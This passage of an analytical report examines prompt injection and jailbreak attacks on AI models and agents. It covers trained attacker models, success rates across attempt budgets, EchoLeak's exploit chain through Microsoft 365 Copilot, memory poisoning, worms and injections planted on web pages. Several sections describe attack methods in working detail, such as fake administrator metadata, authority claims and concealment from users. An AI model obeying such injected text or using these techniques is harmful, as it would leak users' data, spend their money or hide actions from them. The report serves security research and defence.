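The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because GPT-Red could try its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. Wallace and colleagues also tested ordinary GPT-5.5, which did about as well as the humans when it couldn't try out its attacks first, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, so training helped too. It had practised on earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1 itself, although the scenarios were new to it. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than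 people in general, because people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't.

In a second test, GPT-Red attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine Andon Labs had installed in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, orders stock and sets prices. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a close simulation, where it could send messages and watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata to make its message look like it came from a trusted administrator.

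The fourth attacker in the email example took this approach. We can't estimate a success rate from a single vending machine, but the result shows that an attack developed in simulation can work on the real system. However, the simulation was very close to the real system, and an outside attacker would have to build or find one.

GPT-Red's advantage over an untrained model was clearest on hard tasks. On ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier ones and then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

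### A low rate against a familiar attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues report a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios.

Both rates are evidence that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red. They are much weaker evidence about other attackers, partly because GPT-Red finished training before OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on its attacks. GPT-Red could still revise its texts during a test, but it had never been trained against GPT-5.6. A fairer test would be to retrain GPT-Red with GPT-5.6 as a target.

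Wallace and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.6 had simply memorised the attacks. They trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back whole datasets and all of agentic coding from training. On these harder tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, with a best result of 89%. Labelling errors make a perfect score impossible in some cases, but these results are still far worse than one failure in 2,000. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack replayed from the competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. That was a static test, though, since the humans had written those attacks for other models.

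The Climbing the Hill attacker offers an outside check because OpenAI had no part in training it. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train it on Sol, so they took the attacker they had trained against Terra and tested it on Sol unchanged. It succeeded in 2.9% of attempts and broke 7.3% of AgentDyn cases within ten attempts. These were indirect injections on a different benchmark, so the figures don't contradict OpenAI's 0.05%. But they show that Sol is vulnerable to an attacker that was built on a four-billion-parameter model and never trained against Sol. Yin and colleagues think further training could raise the success rate, since the rate against Terra was similarly low at the start of the training stage that succeeded.

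GPT-Red had less training on image-based attacks, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so a low success rate with GPT-Red as the attacker is least informative for those attacks.

### Success rates and technique coverage

Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers on the same 949 AgentDojo scenarios, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They limited each attacker to the computation of one full AUTOPI run, including any training before the attack. AUTOPI needs no training and has two versions. One starts from AgentDojo's static template and keeps rewriting it. The other tries every technique in a taxonomy called PIATLAS and then reworks the failures. PIMiner, another attacker, builds a library of strategies in advance, here by attacking the same model on the same benchmark.

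| Attacker | Trained in advance | Attempts per scenario, at most | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static template | No | 1 | 10.4% | 5 |
| AUTOPI, trying every technique | No | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner | Yes | 32 | 57.3% | 22 |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the template | No | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| Climbing the Hill | Yes | 41 | 84.1% | 21 |

The technique counts for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill come from a separate test with up to 100 attempts per scenario. The equal-cost comparison is also approximate, because Yin and colleagues don't report what their training cost. Damianakis and Psounis estimated it by running one stage on their own hardware, and call the result a lower bound. The training clearly helped on the first attempt, however, when Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of scenarios, compared with 31.9% for PIMiner and 10.4% for the template.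 The first-attempt rate matters most for an attacker who can send only one email.

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, no attacker broke more than six of the 97 scenarios (6.2%). The static template alone broke four, so hundreds of extra attempts gained very little. Differences of one or two scenarios are too small to rank the attackers, and their budgets were also unequal. Neither trained attacker had practised on Haiku, so the result doesn't show how well one trained on Haiku would do.

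The last column of the table measures technique coverage, the share of known techniques that produced at least one successful injection. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful text three times, with the attacker's identity hidden. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful texts claimed some kind of authority, and just as many presented the attacker's goal as a step in the user's task. So an attacker can break most scenarios using much the same argument.

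This makes sense when training rewards only success, because the attacker earns no extra reward for finding a second trick while the first still works. But relying on one trick makes the success rate a poor guide to the target's other weaknesses. If a developer taught a model to distrust claims of authority, Climbing the Hill's success rate might collapse, and the model would look safe even if an instruction written in French still worked. However, the labels don't prove that the claims of authority caused the successes, because these texts usually combined several techniques.

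Narrow attacks can also make poor training material. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Variety is hard to reward because an attacker can make its attacks look more varied just by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant opening words.

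AUTOPI's two versions show the trade-off most directly, since they use the same writing model. At 529 attempts each, the version that rewrites the template broke 67.0% of scenarios using 20 techniques, while the full version, which tries everything, broke 42.9% using 31. AUTOPI would be expected to do well on the number of techniques, because Damianakis and Psounis designed both the taxonomy and the attacker that searches it. They checked this by comparing equal numbers of successes, and the full version still led, with about 23 techniques to PIMiner's 20. The result was less clear on a measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, PIMiner matched AUTOPI on one form of that measure and beat it on another.

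### Reasoning models as jailbreakers

Training an attacker takes some expertise, but using a capable model as one may take very little. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a harmful goal in a system prompt and told them to get another model to fulfill it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the target couldn't see the attackers' steps. Each attacker opened with a greeting and then ran the conversation for ten turns without human help.

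The study is known for its success rate of 97.14%, which is easy to misread. It means that 68 of the 70 harmful requests got the highest harm score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The rates for individual models are more useful:

- DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one of the nine targets, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%.
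- DeepSeek-V3 gave in to at least one attacker on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

Sent directly, the same requests almost never worked. The highest success rate was about 4%, against DeepSeek-V3. The conversations clearly helped, but this control removed the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much the attackers' reasoning contributed. Testing that would have required an attacker without reasoning that followed the same instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues nevertheless warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models can undermine the safety of earlier ones. Their results make this plausible, but Qwen3 235B is an exception. It often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes dropped its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

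Hagendorff and colleagues say the method takes no technical expertise. That is true for someone who copies their system prompt, but the prompt already contained persuasive strategies, and the attacking models mostly used those. As with the DAN prompts, some of the skill was in text that others can reuse. Unlike a DAN prompt, which never changes, a reasoning model can also respond to whatever the target says.

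The targets are now old, and Claude 4 Sonnet already resisted nearly everything in 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The lower demand for skill is more likely to last. Trained attackers can also be small, and the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes some with only one billion parameters that can jailbreak much larger models. Yin and colleagues have released their trained attacker, so others can use it without training their own.

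## How much does the number of attempts matter?

The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained succeeded in 2.9% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol and broke 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. With the same 2.9% chance on every attempt, ten attempts would have broken about 25% of cases. The successes must therefore have been concentrated in a few cases that the attacker broke repeatedly. The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how successes are spread across cases, which an average success rate doesn't show.

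### From one attempt to k attempts

Suppose each attempt at a scenario succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so one result doesn't change the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker breaks the scenario unless every attempt fails, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000.

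Now suppose that 5% of scenarios have a p of 10% and nobody can break the rest. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.5%, but additional attempts soon add very little, because attackers can never break more than 5% of the scenarios.

| Attempts per scenario | ASR@k if every scenario has p = 0.5% | ASR@k if 5% of scenarios have p = 10% and the rest zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
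| 10 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 39% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 5.0% |

Developers can't predict how often a persistent attacker will succeed from the per-attempt success rate alone, but they can use it to calculate an upper limit if attempts are independent. For a given average per-attempt rate p, ASR@k (the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds) is highest when all scenarios are equally vulnerable. When vulnerability varies, more of the successes are repeats in the same few scenarios. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed the limit because p rises from one attempt to the next.

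Testers can also measure ASR@k without assuming that scenarios are alike. They make n attempts at each scenario and count the successes, c. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, the chance that k randomly chosen attempts include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For a scenario with three successes in 100 attempts, this gives an ASR@10 of 27%. The tester then averages over the scenarios. The method works only if the order of the attempts doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. It also can't estimate the ASR for more than n attempts. A scenario with no successes in 100 attempts may be unbreakable, but one with a 1% chance of success per attempt would give the same result 37% of the time.

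### Ten thousand versions of one request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested persistence with almost no skill or learning. Their program randomly changes a forbidden request, for example by scrambling letters inside words, switching capitals and replacing some characters. It sends the result to the target, and a judge checks whether the reply is harmful. If it isn't, the program makes a new random version of the original request. Earlier failures don't guide later versions, so the attack isn't iterative in the sense that PAIR is.

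With up to 10,000 versions of each request, the program got GPT-4o to comply with 89% of harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78%. Both models date from 2024, so these rates don't describe current models. A version that worked once often failed when resent, so some successes depended on chance in how the model sampled its reply.

The more lasting result is the shape of the curve. Hughes and colleagues found that success rates for many models roughly followed a power law in the number of versions, N:

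−log(ASR@N) ≈ a · N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is close to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded, so under the law this share shrinks by a constant factor each time N is multiplied by ten.

That seems odd at first, because the formula for a single request gives a much steeper decline. If every request had the same probability p of being broken on each attempt, the share still unbroken after N attempts would be (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially. With a p of 1%, about 37% of requests would remain unbroken after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000.

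Differences between requests can turn these steep curves into a power law. After k attempts, most requests with a p well above 1/k have broken and most with a p well below 1/k haven't, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of requests whose p is below 1/k. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share is exactly 1/(k + 1), or about 1% after 100 attempts and 0.1% after 1,000. If more requests have a p close to zero, the curve is flatter. For example, if the share of requests with a p below x is √x, the unbroken share is about 0.89/√k, or 9% after 100 attempts and 2.8% after 1,000.

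The power law can come entirely from a mixture of easy and hard requests, as long as enough of them are very hard. It doesn't require the attacker to improve or the model to become easier to break with repeated attempts.

Hughes and colleagues used the law to forecast results at large budgets from results at smaller ones. This is useful when 10,000 attempts per request would be expensive, but the forecast assumes there are always more requests that are only slightly harder to break. If some requests have a p of exactly zero, the real curve will level off, and a test with a small budget may not reveal this.

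### A contest with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by Gray Swan in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, as in this one, the agent had to take the harmful action and then give the user no hint of it. A program usually checked the action, and a model judged the reply.

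Participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting exact duplicates, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, participants could read the agent's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The same 8,648 successes are 12.8% of submissions, four times the rate per attempt.

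The rate for Opus 4.5 is 0.5%, the same as in the ASR@k table. That rate alone is consistent with a model that breaks in 39% of scenarios within 100 attempts or one that breaks in only 5%. Simple counts from the contest can't show which is correct either, because participants chose their own scenarios and could switch between models, whose names were hidden.

For every model, the number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The participants evidently hadn't run out of working attacks, but as a group they didn't become much more efficient either. New scenarios didn't necessarily keep breaking at the same pace, since a slightly edited copy of a working attack could count as another success.

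Dziemian and colleagues let the attackers see the whole conversation before writing the injection and told them the exact tool call they had to cause. They acknowledge that a real attacker would need to find all this out separately, and describe their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong. The information makes the success rates higher than a poorly informed attacker would get, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better. Damianakis and Psounis, whose AUTOPI attacker has similar advantages, explicitly decline to claim a bound.

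Some attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Dziemian and colleagues identified universal strategies that transferred across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. But the 95 successful attacks on Alibaba's Qwen model that they released publicly worked on none of the closed models. The contest may exaggerate how well attacks transfer, because participants could adapt an idea that had worked on one model to the next. Even partial transfer can reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs against a target, since they can test attacks on another model first and use only the best ones on the target.

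### The budgets that developers report

Developers' reports usually gave attack success rates without stating an attempt budget. Anthropic now publishes rates at several budgets, and these show how much the results can differ from the simple formula. The last column of the table gives the formula's ASR@k, which assumes that every scenario has the first-attempt success rate and that attempts are independent.

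| Model and test | First attempt | Larger budget | Equal chances would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

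*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, reports the figures for Opus 4.5. The result after ten attempts was close to what we would expect if every attempt had the same chance of success. But after 100 attempts, 37% of the tests were still unbroken, when fewer than 1% should have been. A mixture of easy and hard scenarios produces this pattern. This is good news for the developer, but persistent attacks still succeeded in 63% of the tests, so the model is hardly secure.

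The first-attempt rate is also nine times the 0.5% that contestants achieved against the same model. Gray Swan described the attacks in this test as "very strong", while the contest's average includes beginners' attempts and failed experiments. So p depends on who writes the attempts as well as on the model.

For Opus 4.6, the effect of repeated attempts depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded within 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, attacks succeeded in only three fewer scenarios with safeguards, which would be weak evidence about the safeguards' general effect.

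In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5 with rival models at 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's much lower figure for Sol, 0.05%, is for direct injections by GPT-Red, so the two companies' figures are for quite different attackers.

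According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of the benchmark's attacks, so the 15 attempts are not 15 rounds in which an attacker studies each failure. The benchmark grew out of the contest, from which Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. A newer model therefore faces texts that people wrote for older ones. Gray Swan also gave the participating companies the attacks on their own models for robustness research, so some familiarity with the material is possible. A low score is still welcome, but it is weaker evidence of how Opus 5 would hold up against an attacker who writes new text for it.

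The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If these were a random sample, a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% would still produce zero successes at least 5% of the time. The result is limited evidence that the problem is solved, especially since an attacker can choose the next scenario.

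According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, its newest model, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But Damianakis and Psounis note, from the same card, that training Opus 5.5 to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions in text that a user pastes into the conversation. More attempts through tool results would not have revealed this weakness.

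Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, gives Gemini 3.8 Flash a survival rate of 60% against a general search with 150 attempts but 36% against a single technique. The number of attempts is a poor measure of an attack's strength by itself if the attacker uses most of them on ideas that don't work.

Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model follows injected instructions in only 0.7% of cases, but doesn't give the number of attempts. In the experiments with agent swarms, attacks on Argon succeeded 34% of the time with the full query budget. The tests probably differ in more than the budget, but a buyer who saw only the 0.7% figure would have a very incomplete picture. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's report, Zvi calls the model's resistance to injection world class but complains that he often couldn't tell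 what the report's scores meant.

### Who can afford to fail?

All of these budgets assume that someone lets the attacker continue. A jailbreaker normally needs an account, and Google, as Zvi describes, monitors use of its models for deliberate misuse and takes action against accounts. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, keeps the account and is back at the start. The chance S of ever succeeding with that account is therefore

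S = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)S, which gives S = p / (p + q − pq)

If p is again 0.5%, an attacker who is never banned will eventually succeed. If one failure in a hundred leads to a ban, the chance of ever succeeding drops to 33%, and if one in twenty does, it drops to 9%. Halving p without any bans would only delay the attacker's success. So even unreliable detection can do more against a persistent attacker than a fairly large improvement in the model.

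An attacker can undo much of this by opening new accounts. With ten accounts and a ban after one failure in twenty, the attacker's chance of success is back up to 62%, assuming the accounts can't be linked to each other. The effectiveness of a ban therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open another account.

An outsider who plants text doesn't need an account on the victim's side, but each failed attempt still risks detection. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan emails, web pages and files before the model plans its next step, separate rules for outgoing links, and another agent that evaluates proposed actions. Each additional suspicious email to the same inbox gives these checks another chance to catch something.

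Computing costs limit attackers less than one might expect. Damianakis and Psounis converted the text generated in each attempt into time on a graphics processor, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

| Attacker | Processor time per attempt, without training |
|---|---|
| AUTOPI | 0.6 seconds |
| Climbing the Hill | 1.8 seconds |
| AutoDojo, which rewrites injections without prior training | 2.9 seconds |
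| PIMiner | about 14 seconds |

At these rates, AUTOPI's full 601 attempts at one scenario take about six minutes of processor time, which is less than PIMiner needs for 32 attempts. Comparing attackers at equal numbers of attempts would therefore favour the one that uses the most processor time per attempt. Attacking a closed model costs more because the attacker also has to pay for the target's replies.

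Diminishing returns are a stronger reason to stop. The Climbing the Hill attacker gained about three percentage points when it was allowed 100 attempts instead of 41, and AUTOPI's template-rewriting version gained about one between 529 attempts and 601. Some of the remaining scenarios may be impossible for any attacker, because the agent can't carry out the malicious task. Damianakis and Psounis estimated this limit with 50 runs in which the agent received each malicious task openly.

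Attackers who rehearse privately avoid both bans and failed emails. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test that reproduces this situation fairly well. A fictitious user mentions private information, such as a passport number, to an assistant and later in the conversation asks it to summarize the latest email. The attacker's email tries to make the assistant send that information to an outside address.

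Google's automated attackers refine the email by trying it on the assistant. One uses an attacker model guided by the estimated probability of success, another searches randomly over added tokens, and a third adapts TAP. Google then tests the finished email on a varied set of conversations that the attacker has not seen. The attacker may have failed hundreds of times while refining the email, but this final test is close to a real attack, in which one email has to work in an unfamiliar conversation. However, the attacker refines the email on the same AI system that it targets.

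An attacker can also spread the attempts over many people by sending the same email to thousands of inboxes. For this attacker, the per-attempt success rate matters more than ASR@k. Suppose 10,000 assistants read the email and the average success rate is 0.5%. The expected number of victims is 50, whether every assistant has a 0.5% chance of following the injected instructions or 5% of them have a 10% chance and the rest have none. Concentrating the risk in a few assistants protects most people from a persistent attacker, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of victims of a mass mailing.

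The actual total could be far from 50, because identical texts sent to identical models tend to succeed or fail together. Rehearsal lets the attacker discard texts that would fail everywhere. Mass mailing is also easier to detect than a single targeted email, because the provider may notice the same strange paragraph in thousands of inboxes and block it before most assistants have read it.

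## What have real attackers done so far?

Most of the attackers described so far were researchers. Evidence about attacks outside the laboratory comes in three kinds, which the press often conflates. Researchers publish many demonstrations of attacks on live products, after the vendor has fixed the fault. Security companies easily find instructions planted on public web pages, but they usually don't know whether any AI system obeyed them. Investigators have only rarely confirmed that a prompt injection attack harmed someone.

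### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's work email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's published account. The attacker can email an employee but can't use the company's Copilot or see its answers. The employee only has to ask Copilot a work question at some point. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because data can leak without the employee clicking anything.

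The attack had to get past a separate protection at almost every step:

1. The attacker sends an email. Microsoft had a classifier that looked for injected instructions, but the email reads like a business request to its human recipient, and the classifier lets it through.
2. The employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, so the attacker's text and the company's secrets are now in the same context.
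3. The planted text gets Copilot to write sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed links to outside sites, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The address is formatted as an image, so the employee's app tries to load it automatically. The app accepts images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch outside addresses on request. The attacker's server receives that request, with the data in it.

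The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen nothing worse than a broken image.

Without the last step, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack on the same product that did require a click. A researcher found the vulnerability in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement on 11 June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Data was exfiltrated only in the researchers' own test, though Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. Microsoft rated the fault's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent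 Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure only how much damage an attack could do and don't show how often attacks happen.

Researchers keep finding new attacks of this sort. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days in July 2026. One team did it by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Is it malware?

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi, January 2026) argues that "prompt injection" is no longer an adequate term for attacks like EchoLeak. It calls them "promptware", malware that consists of a prompt. The paper applies the kill chain, conventional security's list of the stages an intruder goes through, to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The last column counts the cases that reach each stage, according to the paper's table.

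| Stage | What happens | Cases, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what tools and data it has | 1 |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | 17 |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | 2 |
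| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The model steals data, spends money or runs code | 36 |

An attack can skip stages, and none of the 36 attacks goes through more than five. The abstract gives the number that go through four or more as at least 21, the introduction gives it as 15, and the table adds up to 22.

Persistence and lateral movement change what a threat model has to assume about the attacker. A stranger who sends one email to someone else's assistant may get several attempts without doing anything more, because the assistant may retrieve the email again for later questions if it stays in the inbox. If the planted text has a 2% chance of working each time and the chances are independent, it has an 18% chance of working at least once in ten readings. Real readings are not fully independent because the text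 stays the same, although the user's request changes.

Brodt and colleagues call this retrieval-dependent persistence. In the stronger kind, retrieval-independent persistence, the attack writes itself into the assistant's long-term memory, which the product adds to every conversation. One successful injection then affects all later sessions, whatever the user asks about. In October 2024, a researcher planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new orders. This lets an attacker change the goal after the injection has worked.

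With lateral movement, an attacker doesn't have to reach each victim directly. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy the attacker's text into the messages they sent, where other assistants would read it. Suppose each compromised assistant passes the text to m others, and each of these obeys it with probability p. Each victim then produces m × p new victims on average, and the worm keeps growing only if that number is above 1. If p is 0.5%, each assistant would have to reach more than 200 others. A worm therefore needs either a very reliable injection or agents that each reach a large number of others.

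However, 35 of the 36 cases are tests by researchers or journalists, and only one clearly moved money. In November 2024, someone got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, on the 482nd attempt. Freysa was a public game and the money was the prize, although Brodt and colleagues call this a heist. They also cite a theft from aixbt, a cryptocurrency bot, as an example of financial harm, but a headline in their reference list attributes that loss to unauthorised access to a dashboard, which is an ordinary break-in.

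Earlier work also weakens the claim that attacks have evolved from three stages to five. Morris II already had five stages in early 2024, and Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated poisoned memory, remote control and a worm on mock applications in 2023. The main change is that real products now have the memory and tools these attacks need.

The number of stages also depends on generous definitions. EchoLeak counts as persistent because its email stays in the mailbox, as nearly every email does. Nine of the 17 persistent cases are retrieval-dependent in this way. If they are not counted as persistent, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17.

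The comparison with malware is still useful because it draws attention to what happens after an injection succeeds. An assistant with no memory and no way to send data out is much safer than one with both, even if both models are equally easy to fool. But unlike a program, which runs the same way every time, a prompt may fail on the next model or even the next try. Vendors can also fix a fault in a hosted assistant for everyone at once, as Microsoft did. In several of the cases, the prompt only got the agent to run the attacker's code, and conventional malware carried out the rest of the attack.

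### What people plant on web pages

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, to find out what people other than researchers are trying. It looked for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether each was out of place on its page, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, begins its March 2026 article on web-based injections by telling AI agents not to follow the examples.

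Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Google found no significant number of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025. Injections in the malicious category rose 32% from a small base between November 2025 and February 2026.

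Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mixture on a larger scale in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page per 100,000 addresses. Most of the injections came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments and metadata. The researchers also ran 5,200 experiments with 13 models to test whether such text works. Smaller models complied at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and less often when they received it with its structure intact.

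Press reports of individual examples sound more alarming. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reported instructions designed for financial fraud, data destruction and the theft of API keys, which are passwords for online services. The research comes from Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint. Some of the ten do look malicious. One is an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, another directs the agent to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete files.

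Others look more like jokes or self-promotion by the site's owner. One asks for a poem about corn, and another asks AI systems to credit the site's author and keep inserting the word "cows". Sewani calls one of the ten the most technically sophisticated and suggests that its label, "AI funnies", is there to fool anyone who inspects the page, but the simpler explanation is that it was meant as a joke. The post concludes that attackers have "actively weaponized" the technique, but it reports no agents that obeyed and no victims. Sewani also takes the templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tooling, though people copying a joke from one another would also produce shared templates.

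Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a payment lure that is much harder to dismiss. Attackers built a fake documentation page for a programming library and filled it with search terms so that coding agents would find it. They used hidden text and metadata to tell the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and they offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. The same person or group had ten code repositories linked to similar sites. Like the most successful laboratory attackers, they presented the harmful action as a step in the agent's own task.

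Zscaler tested the page on an agent with no spending limit, in a sandbox with no real funds. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat it as the official site. It fooled two of the 26 models, each in a different test, but fooled none when the models also saw the real site.

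Nobody has shown that a real agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, and the site also targeted human developers. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker might have kept the price low to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts, which is a plausible guess. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report contains no evidence of losses by users of AI agents.

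### Closer to real harm

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents. Developing these tools is evidence of intent, but not of successful attacks.

A case from October 2026 came closer to doing damage. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the company Forever Security found a malicious file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file had a name that coding agents look for, and they treat the contents of such files as standing instructions. It resembled ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and hand over login tokens. Forever Security says that it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage, and that it reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and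 Anthropic's Claude Code. The company couldn't establish how the file had arrived, but suspects that a compromised website made the browser download it.

A legitimate company has also used prompt injection. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that asked for data from the user's computer (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). The company had been using these prompts to combat abuse of its services. Threat models usually assume that an attacker might plant text in a service the user has chosen to connect to, but here the service itself wrote the text.

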